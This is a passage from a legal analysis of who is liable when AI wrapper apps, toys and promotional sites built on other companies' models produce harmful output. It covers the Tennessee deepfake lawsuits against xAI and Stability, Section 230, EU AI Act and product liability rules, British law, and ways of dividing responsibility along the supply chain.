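In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers brought a case that looked closer to one involving a wrapper app. Someone they knew had used an app on his phone to turn ordinary photos of them into sexual images, which he then traded online. This was deliberate abuse, so the case offers little guidance on innocent requests that go wrong. But the teenagers sued xAI, the alleged model provider, rather than the unnamed app, so their case may test how far liability extends beyond the app to the companies behind it.

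In the original complaint, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (Lieff Cabraser, 2026), the teenagers' lawyers alleged that the app had licensed xAI's Grok model or otherwise bought access to it. The police were their source for the link to Grok. They made the claim about the licence "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but could not yet prove it. *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) quotes their accusation that xAI was trying to "outsource the liability" by selling to app makers, often outside the United States.

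xAI had not published the Grok model, so any app using it had to send requests to xAI's servers through an API. The lawyers argued that those servers created each image, held it and sent it back. If so, xAI itself produced and distributed the illegal images, through a middleman, and the teenagers could sue it under a federal law for victims of such images, as well as for defective design and negligence. But the federal offences require knowledge, and a company whose servers automatically process millions of requests will argue that it did not know about these images.

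The complaint cites as evidence an API for images and video that xAI announced on 28 January 2026, about a month after police arrested the alleged perpetrator. The app could have had earlier access by another route, but the launch doesn't prove that it did.

In July 2026 the lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant and changed the claim to allege that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's image tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Two new plaintiffs, who allege that other people made images of them directly with Grok, joined the claims against xAI. According to Lieff Cabraser, the case now has one proposed class for people depicted in images from Grok and another for people depicted in images from apps built on Stability's models. The question of whether a supplier is liable for someone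 else's app therefore now mainly concerns Stability.

Four months into the case, the plaintiffs were naming a different supplier for the same app. They could draw on a criminal investigation and a seized phone. Someone with only a screenshot from a holiday promotion would probably find it much harder to identify the model.

Stability's models are open-weight, so the plaintiffs cannot argue that its servers made the images and must rely on what the company did before release. They allege that Stability trained early versions on data containing abuse material, added stronger restrictions in version 2.0 and then loosened them after users complained. If true, this would be unusually good evidence for a design defect claim, since Stability had already made the safer alternative. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* adds the allegation that the rollback led to a range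 of "nudify" apps based on Stability's models.

Stability told NPR that it had robust safeguards and that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong". It can also argue that an app maker could have removed any restriction, so a safer release might not have protected these teenagers. To answer that argument, the plaintiffs will probably have to find out which version of the model the app used and how the app's maker had changed it. No ruling has been reported on whether their claims can go to trial.

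A separate proposed class action against xAI involves no outside app, so it will not settle whether xAI is liable for its customers' products. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes four plaintiffs who say that Grok itself made sexual images of them, in most cases after they posted ordinary photos on X, the social network under the same ownership. xAI argued that three of them had clicked a button marked "Got it" and so accepted terms requiring them to sue in Texas. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge refused to pause or move the case.

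### Section 230 and whose content it is

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, generally protects an online service from liability for content that someone else provides. A restaurant normally can't sue a review site over a customer's false review. But the law doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the content. This exception is hard to apply to an app that runs on another company's model, because the app owner can attribute the output to the model provider and the provider can attribute it to the user.

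The lottery could argue that it only displayed a picture generated by another company's model, and that it did not choose the pose or remove the clothes. The visitor would reply that the lottery commissioned the pictures, and that its agency wrote the instructions, selected the scenes and put the lottery's logo on the result. The lottery's promotion existed to create pictures, unlike a review site, which publishes what strangers decide to send it. Her argument seems stronger, though the lottery would have a better case if it had simply linked to another company's chatbot.

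The provider could argue that its model is a neutral tool that turns a user's request into an image. That argument is plausible when someone types a detailed request for an illegal picture, and that person is certainly to blame. It fits poorly with the holiday promotion, in which a visitor uploaded a picture of her face and a virtual dart picked the destination. Nothing she supplied was sexual, so the nudity must have come from the model or from something the agency added.

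A ruling on advertisements supports claimants. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) discusses *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors said they had lost money to fraudulent share promotions on Facebook and Instagram. The scammers had allegedly used a Meta tool to generate more text and images from their message. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, reasoning that although the scammers had inspired the wording, it was "still the creation of Meta".

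On the same day, the same judge dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta had spread scammers' ads to more people. So Section 230 protected Meta when it distributed other people's content but not, on the alleged facts, when its AI generated some of the content. Goldman suggests that Section 230 may rarely apply to new material that a model generates.

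The investors still lost. In June 2026 the judge ruled that if Meta had made false statements that led them to buy shares, their case was really about securities fraud, and federal law barred them from bringing it under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July for the same reason. That bar would not apply to a claim about a humiliating picture, but because of the dismissals, the reasoning on Section 230 comes from only one trial judge at an early stage.

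Two other points in *Bouck* could matter to wrapper apps. Meta said it did not know about the fraud because software, not people, had reviewed the ads. The judge replied that Meta could not use its own choice of software to claim ignorance. An app owner that relies entirely on a safety filter might get the same answer, although Goldman criticises the judge for giving too little attention to what it means for a machine to know something. The judge also held that Meta's rules against scam ads placed duties on its users and did not promise that the ads would not appear. A parent who sued OpenAI for breaking its own usage policy would probably fail for the same reason.

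An appeals court ruling on social media may make the Section 230 defence less useful. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reported in August that the federal appeals court for California and other western states had described Section 230 as a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A judge can still dismiss a case early if the defence clearly applies. Otherwise, the company may first have to hand over documents, which could show the claimant whose model made the picture.

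*US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the Tennessee case as another possible test. The plaintiffs also sued under a trafficking law because Congress has exempted some trafficking claims from Section 230, but they would have to show that the company itself broke that law. Canada has no statute equivalent to Section 230, so a Canadian app owner would have to rely on ordinary defences.

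### Laws aimed at AI defences

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the provider, the integrator and the app owner. In a California court, it would rule out Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

AB 316 bars every defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it leaves other defences in place. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was at fault. For example, a lottery sued in California could argue that the provider had trained the model badly.

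The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. A company that deploys someone else's system would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to its customers, which could invalidate liability caps like those in the standard API terms.

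For a wrapper app, much would depend on whether a system prompt or a looser filter counts as a substantial modification. If it doesn't, most of the liability would move from the lottery to the provider. The bill had not become law by early 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Why claimants look to suppliers

A claimant may want to sue a supplier even when the claim against the app owner is stronger, because the owner may be unable to pay. Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. Disney bid $20 million to license some of its technology, and a newly formed company bid $10 million for the rest, including the app, its models and its users' conversations. The bids total $30 million, a little over 1% of the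 company's $2.7 billion deal with Google two years earlier.

Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises what happens to its debts. The filing generally pauses lawsuits against the company. The company usually has to pay lenders that hold collateral, and the costs of the bankruptcy itself, before it pays people with injury claims. If 200 people had valid claims of $1 million each and the whole $30 million were available to them, each would receive $150,000, though in practice they would probably get less.

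The pause does not normally protect other defendants, so claimants can usually continue against a supplier such as Google. The supplier may get little from any indemnity the bankrupt app owner gave it. The sale may also transfer the conversations claimants need as evidence to a buyer that had nothing to do with the app. Claimants' lawyers should ask the bankruptcy court to require whoever holds the records to preserve them.

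Few small toy makers or marketing agencies have even $30 million. A state lottery has the state's backing, so a claimant against it has less need to seek money from the model provider.

### A hypothetical claim over the lottery picture

In a hypothetical case, a visitor like Megan can prove that the Washington's Lottery site generated a topless picture of her, and she sues the state, the advertising agency and the model provider under Washington law.

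Washington State has given up most of its immunity and is liable for its wrongful conduct to the same extent as a private person or company. The visitor would have to file a claim with the state and wait 60 days before suing. The federal government has kept more of its immunity, including for misrepresentation claims, so a parent who relied on bad advice reached through realfood.gov would have a much harder case.

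Her main claim against the state would be negligence. The lottery's rule that people in the pictures be fully clothed would help both sides, because it shows that someone had foreseen the danger and that the lottery had tried to prevent it. She would want to know how many pictures the lottery or its agency tested and whether any broke the rule. If the agency had seen three topless pictures in testing and the lottery launched anyway, she would have a strong case. If they had reviewed 3,000 without finding one, the state could plausibly say it had been careful.

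A privacy claim would be fairly weak. Claims for publicising private facts or presenting someone in a false light generally require the defendant to have spread the material widely, but the site showed the picture only to her, and she gave it to a radio show herself. The result could be different if the promotion had posted its pictures in a public gallery.

| Defendant | Best claim | Evidence that would help her | Main difficulty |
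|---|---|---|---|
| State lottery | Negligence | Warnings before launch; poor testing | Its rules on clothing may show reasonable care |
| Advertising agency | Negligence or defective design | Filter settings; a safer design it rejected | It may say a website is not a product, and it may have little money |
| Model provider | Defective component | Similar pictures from the same model; earlier complaints | She has to identify the model and overcome a Section 230 defence |

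Washington's product liability law covers the makers of component parts, which would help her against the provider. But it defines a product as an object that can be delivered, and both the provider and the agency would argue that a website or an online model is not an object. The ruling that Character.AI was a product applied Florida law, so a Washington judge could decide differently.

She would also have to prove where the picture came from. A screenshot would help, but the original file and the site's records would be much better evidence. She generally has three years to bring a negligence claim in Washington, but the provider may delete its logs after 30 days. Her lawyer should therefore write to the lottery and the agency at once, demanding that they keep every record and pass the demand on to their suppliers. Running the same photo through the site again would prove little, because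 the model would produce a different picture.

Even a strong case might not be worth much money, because the visitor has no medical bills or lost wages, only distress. Washington courts usually require objective symptoms of distress when negligence has caused no physical injury. In *Bylsma v. Burger King* (2013), the state's supreme court held that a police officer who found spit in his hamburger before eating any of it could recover for emotional distress under the product liability law, if his reaction was reasonable and he had objective symptoms. The visitor could argue that an unexpected topless picture of herself is comparably upsetting, but she would probably need a doctor's evidence. Washington also does not allow punitive damages unless a statute provides for them.

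Suppose a jury sets her damages at $30,000 and finds the lottery 40% at fault, the agency 40% and the provider 20%. Because she was not at fault, Washington law makes each defendant she wins against liable for the combined shares of all of them. If she wins against all three, she can collect the full $30,000 from the lottery. If she sues only the lottery, it can blame the two absent companies and pay only its own share of $12,000. In some other states, the lottery alone might have to pay the full amount.

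This gives her a reason to sue every company in the chain and gives the lottery a reason to identify them. A defendant in Washington that wants a jury to assign part of the fault to an absent company has to say so in its formal response and name the company if it knows the name. The lottery could decline to tell Ars Technica whose model it had used, but if it also withheld the name in court, it could have to pay the provider's 20% share itself.

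Any indemnities between the companies would not change what the visitor receives, but her own costs would reduce it, since American claimants normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. If an expert charged $15,000 to explain how the image model worked and her lawyer took a third of the award, she would have $5,000 left. A modest settlement before trial could easily leave her with more.

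## What do European Union and British law require of each company?

European Union law puts most duties on the company whose name is on the app, even if another company trained the model. For an ordinary consumer app, those duties have mainly been to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned certain AI systems that make sexual images of real people, and from 9 December new liability rules treat software as a product. Britain has no general AI law and still relies on a product liability law from 1987.

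### "Provider" in the AI Act often means the app owner

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and its rules have been taking effect in stages since 2025. *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

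A lottery that hires an agency to build a holiday-picture site becomes the system's provider when it launches the site under its own name, because it has had the system developed. The company that trained the model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and has separate duties. An app owner that calls OpenAI its provider could easily assume, mistakenly, that all the Act's provider duties belong to OpenAI.

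Reed and colleagues also find the Act's terms unhelpful. They would reserve "deployer" for the firms in between, which adapt a model to a more specific use. Under the Act's own definitions, an agency that builds a site for a lottery may be neither a provider nor a deployer, so its duties may come mostly from its contract with the lottery.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give the example of a company that is not a deployer because it commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. A lottery with a selfie site is in a different position because it has ordered a working AI system for the public to use, not a finished advertisement.

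The lottery would have a better argument that it isn't the provider if it only put its logo on a ready-made picture tool. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that anyone who puts their name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider. That rule doesn't cover low-risk systems, so the lottery could say that it neither developed the tool nor had it developed. This argument is weaker once an agency has written a system prompt and chosen the scenes.

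A toy maker that sells an AI toy in the EU under its own name is the system's provider, even if based in Singapore or California. The family that buys the toy is not a deployer, because it uses the toy privately. A city that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name is the chatbot's provider. If the city instead uses a vendor's ready-made chatbot under the vendor's name, it is only a deployer.

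| Product offered in the EU | Provider of the AI system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday-picture site built to order, under the lottery's name | Lottery | Lottery |
| Agency's own branded picture tool, used in a lottery promotion | Agency | Lottery |
| Talking toy | Toy maker | Nobody, when a family uses it at home |
| City chatbot built to order, under the city's name | City | City |
| Link to another company's chatbot | Chatbot company | Probably nobody, when visitors use it privately |

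The last row is uncertain. The European Commission describes a deployer as taking responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used. A public body that only adds a button, as realfood.gov did, could argue that it does not fit this description. A regulator might reply that the body chose the chatbot and invited people to rely on it.

### A low-risk app has few duties

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice, or if it meets certain conditions as part of a regulated product. A holiday-picture site is not high-risk, and neither is a city chatbot that answers general questions about opening hours or permits. A chatbot that helped to decide who receives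 a benefit would probably be high-risk.

The owner of a low-risk app therefore has no general duty under the Act to test for nudity or dangerous advice before launch. It doesn't have to register the app or report serious incidents to a regulator, but it does have transparency duties, which began on 2 August 2026.

The system's provider must design it so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission lists public service chatbots and robotic companion pets among the systems this covers. If children may use the system, the notice has to be suitable for their age and easy to understand. A three-year-old would not understand a notice in the manual, so a talking toy bear would do better to say aloud that it is a computer. Its maker should not rely on the exception for obvious cases, since a small child may think the bear is alive.

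The holiday site may not need this notice. The Commission says the duty does not cover virtual try-on tools, and a site that takes one selfie and returns one picture works much the same way. But the site's provider must still mark its pictures in a form that software can detect. Providers whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December to start.

Deployers have to disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of a visitor on a beach she has never been to may well qualify, even if she asked for it. A lottery that is both provider and deployer would then need both the hidden mark and a visible label. The Act places no duty on the visitor if she shares the picture privately.

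A topless picture of the visitor could carry both labels and satisfy all these transparency rules. The rules help people judge what they are looking at, but do very little for someone harmed by the content.

The Act also requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, they had a stricter duty to ensure that this understanding was sufficient.

Some older bans also cover low-risk apps. Since February 2025, nobody may market or use an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age if it materially distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A toy that kept daring a child to climb higher furniture could break this rule, but one that told a child once where to find matches probably would not.

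### What the model provider has to tell the app maker

Since August 2025 the Act has required model providers to give information to companies that want to build their models into AI systems, although providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the information must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Model providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training.

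The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the usage policy and, where applicable, the source of the training data and how the developer selected it. An agency could use this to ask whether the developer removed sexual images before training. The list doesn't include test results, such as how often the model undresses people in ordinary photos. An agency could argue that this is a limitation it needs to understand, but a model provider can protect its trade secrets and may offer only a general warning.

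The information may also go to the wrong company. The Act entitles the system's provider to it. For the holiday site, that provider is the lottery, but the agency has the account with the model provider. The lottery should ask the model provider for the documents before launch, or require the agency to pass them on.

Developers of open-weight models are exempt from this duty if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the required technical details. The exemption does not cover models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An agency that downloads a small image model may therefore get no documents, even though it has the most to find out for itself.

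A July 2026 amendment applies when one company takes over as the provider of another's high-risk system. The original provider must then generally tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. A toy maker or lottery would benefit from the same information, but the amendment does not help them if their product is low-risk.

### The ban on systems that make sexual images of real people

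The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the new ban after the spread of "nudification" apps, which alter photographs to make people appear naked. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

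In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, one of the politicians who led the negotiations, called the measure an "outright ban" on nudification apps. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets conditions on the ban for general-purpose systems. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such images. The provider also breaks the ban if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

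Suppose a European lottery's site produces a picture like the one Megan described in Washington. The picture would fall within the definition, because the European Union's list of intimate parts includes exposed female breasts. A regulator could also call the result foreseeable, since news outlets have reported on image models undressing women since at least 2022. Reproducibility is harder to judge. A fault that recurred with every tightly cropped portrait would clearly be reproducible, but the lottery could argue that one bad picture among thousands, which nobody managed to repeat, was not.

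The lottery would also have to defend its safeguards. The regulation's preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and acting on complaints. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A written rule that everyone must be clothed would be weak evidence without test results. The lottery would also take a considerable risk if it left the site up after a complaint because the settings looked correct, as Washington's Lottery did at first.

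The outcome would differ if the agency ran the promotion as a tool under its own brand and the lottery were only a deployer. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such images. The preamble expressly excludes images made by accident, even when the provider should have installed better safeguards. Cautious lotteries may therefore prefer to keep the agency's brand on the tool, and the public would then at least know who supplied it.

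The ban applies to AI systems, and a model on its own is not a system under the Act. A model provider clearly has to comply for its own chatbot, but for someone else's app built on its model, the burden may fall mainly on the app owner. Euronews (2026), however, reported that the ban moves the main burden from individual users to the companies building the models, and quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying "we are going against the technology itself".

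The ban would not have stopped Kumma's sexual conversations, because the bear described sexual practices but did not depict an identifiable person. It might break the rule against exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but a regulator would have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm.

National authorities will supervise most apps that run on another company's model. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive power over a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or group made both, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office would therefore supervise ChatGPT, while a national authority would supervise a lottery's site built on OpenAI's model. The Commission would still supervise the model itself, so a single harmful picture could involve two regulators. National authorities supervise toys even if the maker trained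 its own model.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the bans, and €15 million or 3% for breaking the transparency rules. In each case, the maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small firms. Each country decides how far it can fine its own public bodies, so a state lottery or a city may face a smaller fine or none. The person in the picture does not receive the fine and has to claim compensation separately.

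### New liability rules from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the injured person doesn't prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

The new directive treats software as a product. Its preamble counts AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*, explains that the makers of both the finished product and the defective component may have to compensate the injured person. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them and leave the companies to divide it afterwards.

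A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the needs of the product's intended users, so a toy bear for small children has to meet a higher standard than a chatbot for adults.

Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised. A woman humiliated by a topless picture but with no diagnosed condition has no claim under the directive. She might have one under national privacy law or the EU's data protection law, which allows compensation for distress.

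If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant must show that the defect or link is at least likely. These rules would greatly help a family that has no access to an app's system prompt or logs, although the family still couldn't get logs that the model provider had deleted after 30 days.

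A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, but the liability caps in API contracts can still determine how the companies share the cost. A small software firm can also agree with the maker of the finished product that the maker will not seek repayment from the firm. Such an agreement could protect a small integrator but not OpenAI or Google.

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A toy maker that puts such a model into its bear is still liable for the bear. Whether the exemption covers a model that a large technology company gives away is open to dispute, since free models can win customers for the company's paid services.

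The argument that the American publisher of the mushroom guide used successfully has also succeeded in Europe. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a reader had a toxic reaction after an Austrian newspaper advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes mere information from the definition of a product, so here too parents would have a stronger claim if they blamed a missing filter rather than the advice itself.

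EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive normally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it, so claimants in a country that missed the deadline would have to rely on older rules, which the courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. Anyone claiming in the first months should check the national law before relying on the directive's wording.

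### A worked example with an imported toy

*This hypothetical example assumes that Belgium has adopted the directive.* In March 2027 a family in Belgium buys a talking rabbit for their six-year-old daughter. A company in Vietnam makes it, a Dutch company imports it and an online shop sells it. The rabbit sends everything the girl says to an American company's model through an API. Over several months the rabbit tells her increasingly frightening stories about strangers who take parents away. She stops sleeping, and a psychiatrist diagnoses an anxiety disorder. The treatment and other damages come to €30,000.

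The maker is the obvious defendant because it chose a model built for adults, wrote the system prompt and put its name on the rabbit. It would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem, because consumer groups had published similar findings in 2025. But it may have no assets in the EU that a court could seize, and enforcing a Belgian judgment in Vietnam could cost more than €30,000.

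The Dutch importer is the more practical company to sue. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable, even if it never inspected the product. The parents can claim the full €30,000 from the importer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. A sensible importer would therefore ask for test results and proof of insurance before ordering any AI toys.

If the family had ordered the rabbit directly from Vietnam, there might be no importer. The parents could then seek compensation from the maker's authorised representative in the EU or, if there was none, from a fulfilment company, which stores and sends out goods for other sellers. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* lists both among the businesses that can be liable. A postal service that only carried the parcel would not count as a fulfilment company.

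The online shop can usually avoid liability by cooperating. If the parents cannot identify a liable company in the EU, they can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier, and the shop becomes liable if it does not answer within a month. This rule would have been useful against the website that sold the untraceable toy tested by the BBC if the sale had taken place in the EU under the new law. A marketplace that merely hosts other sellers can be liable in this way only if it presents the toy so that an average buyer would think the marketplace itself, or a seller under its control, was supplying it.

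The American model provider can be liable as the maker of a component, because the directive covers software and digital services that a product needs to work. The parents would have to show that the model was defective and that it made the rabbit defective. The provider has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished toy. It would cite the system prompt and the missing filter, and argue that frightening stories are acceptable for adults.

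I think a court would probably accept that defence if the maker had ignored clear warnings about children.

The provider's case would be weaker if it had promoted the model for children's products, or if it knew that the model's safeguards weakened in long conversations and had not told the maker. The court could order the provider to disclose documents that would show either.

If the importer passes the cost back to the maker, the liability cap in the maker's API contract may leave it little to recover from the model provider.

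### EU toy safety rules and the wait until 2030

The EU's Toy Safety Regulation (2025/2509) will require makers to assess the mental health risks of connected toys from 1 August 2030. Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*, wrote that the new rules already require this. The regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026, but this duty does not apply yet.

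Until then, the 2009 Toy Safety Directive applies. It requires that toys not endanger children's health or safety in foreseeable use, taking account of how children behave. A toy bear that explains how to light a match arguably fails that test, although the directive's detailed requirements deal with hazards such as small parts, chemicals and fire. The EU's general product safety rules, which have applied since December 2024, cover some of what the directive leaves out, and their preamble mentions the risks that connected products pose to children's mental health. Authorities therefore already have legal grounds to remove a dangerous AI toy, but makers have no detailed standard for what a toy may say.

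The AI Act could eventually add much stricter duties if a toy's AI counts as high-risk, which depends on whether the AI is a safety component and whether the toy needs an outside assessment. According to the July 2026 preamble, AI does not become a safety component merely by being inside a regulated product. A toy maker will say that its chatbot is for entertainment. But the amended Act also counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and parents could say that this describes a toy bear that gives dangerous advice. The high-risk rules begin to apply to products such as toys on 2 August 2028.

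| Date | What begins to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age |
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duty to inform app makers, for new models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI notices and labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent; marking duty for older systems |
| After 9 December 2026 | Revised product liability rules, for newly marketed products |
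| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |
| 1 August 2030 | Toy makers' duty to assess mental health risks |

### Britain

Britain's closest equivalent to a chatbot law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces. As passed, the Act covered services where users share content with one another, search services and pornography sites. A chatbot could fall under it by searching the web or by letting users share characters they had made. A toy that talks only to its owner, or a site that generates images only for the visitor who requests them, was largely outside it. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The extension would not cover most of what Kumma told PIRG's researchers, such as where people keep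 matches, because that content is legal.

A 2025 law made it a criminal offence in England and Wales to intentionally create, or ask someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without consent. A picture that a lottery promotion produced by accident would not meet the requirement of intent.

A British family seeking compensation would rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's 1985 directive. Under the Act, the manufacturer of a defective product is liable, as are the importer into Britain and any company that presents itself as the manufacturer. A shop can be liable if it fails to identify its supplier within a reasonable time. The Act covers harm to mental health as well as physical injury, so the parents in the rabbit example could make a similar claim against a British importer.

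Parents would find it harder to claim against the model provider. The 1987 Act covers components, but it long predates toys that send children's questions to a server in another country. A court would have to decide whether a remote model is part of the toy. Parents also could not rely on the EU's new presumptions about defects. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began reviewing these rules in 2025, partly because of AI.

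The parents could sue the model provider for negligence instead. Reed and colleagues point out that people's legal responsibility for the failure of a machine they use depends on whether they could have foreseen the risk and what they did to prevent it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, consulted in January 2026 on a draft statement of how English law applies to harm from AI. Such a statement can guide judges but does not bind them.

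British toy safety rules resemble the EU's 2009 directive. They require a toy to be safe in foreseeable use and focus on physical hazards. A call for evidence on how the rules should cover AI products closed on 6 October 2026. According to Stan, a group of MPs and peers wrote to ministers and retailers on 3 November. They wanted shops to stop selling AI toys until independent tests had shown they were safe, and a ban on chatbot toys for under-16s.

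Some toy makers want rules too. Paul Clarke, founder of the Southampton company Play Tech AI, told the BBC that "we're crying out for the industry to be regulated". Careful makers have good reason to want regulation, because they pay for testing that cheaper competitors can skip.

British authorities can already order a seller to withdraw a particular toy they find unsafe. Stopping the sale of all AI toys would probably require new regulations, and ministers would need to decide which tests a toy must pass to be sold again.

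## How should responsibility be divided?

Each company behind a wrapper app can prevent some faults that the others cannot. If the law makes one of them answer for everything, the rest have little reason to fix the faults within their control. The main choices are to hold the app owner liable, to hold the model provider liable, or to impose joint liability, which lets the injured person collect the full amount from any company at fault and leaves the companies to settle their shares afterwards. Joint liability protects the injured person best, but it can make a company that did little wrong pay the full amount.

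### Why each company looks to the next

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company usually knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond that, so often no company knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks of the whole product. *Position is Power* (2025) applies the idea to system prompts, where several companies in a chain can each add instructions but see only their own.

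*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and lists supply chains that cross company boundaries among the conditions under which accountability for AI is unachievable. That seems too pessimistic for a lottery promotion. The lottery can take its site down without understanding the model, and a court can order a company to pay without finding exactly what in the model caused the harmful output.

Engineers' ideas about their own jobs add to the difficulty. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports on interviews with 27 people who build AI. The interviewees accepted that AI could do harm but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One, who worked on general tools, compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer produces gun barrels, and did not know how he could stop the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer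 who built translation demos said that "final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead much closer to the finished product was relieved that program managers dealt with the users.

These interviews predate ChatGPT, and 27 people cannot represent a whole industry. In one hopeful case, a client wanted software to track garment workers on 15-hour shifts. After an engineer watched the client's videos of them, her team let the project slide until the client gave up. Seeing the people affected changed how she acted. A model provider's engineers might likewise take more interest in a talking bear if parents' complaints reached them. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, suggests that companies spell out who is responsible for which ethical task and build better connections between the people doing the work.

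### Holding the app owner liable

The app owner decided to launch the product, chose its audience and hoped to gain from it. It can also withdraw the product at once. Reed and colleagues want a firm that uses AI in a regulated business to remain primarily responsible, though they would add duties for its suppliers. (Microsoft, which sells access to AI models, funded their research.) The argument for holding the app owner responsible is even stronger when the owner is a toy maker, because it alone decided that a small child should talk to the model.

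But many app owners cannot inspect the model, let alone repair it. When the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Cobbe and colleagues feared it would make firms far down the supply chain responsible for how another company had trained and tested its model. They thought those firms would be unable to comply and might pretend to. The final Act gives model providers some duties, but a lottery sued over a topless picture would still pay for the output of a model it could not change.

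Making app owners pay for harmful outputs may not lead to better models, though in theory the owners would demand them from their suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues note that a few companies supply the leading models, often on terms that customers cannot negotiate, so customers have little leverage.

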